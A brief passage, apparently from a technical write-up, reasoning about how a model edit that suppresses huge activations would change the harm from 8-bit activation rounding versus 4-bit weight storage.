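The same edit would help explain the low-precision results. If it also prevents the huge activations, rounding the layers' outputs to 8 bits should do less harm than in the original model. Storing the weights in 4 bits should still do about as much harm, because the edit leaves the large weights in place.
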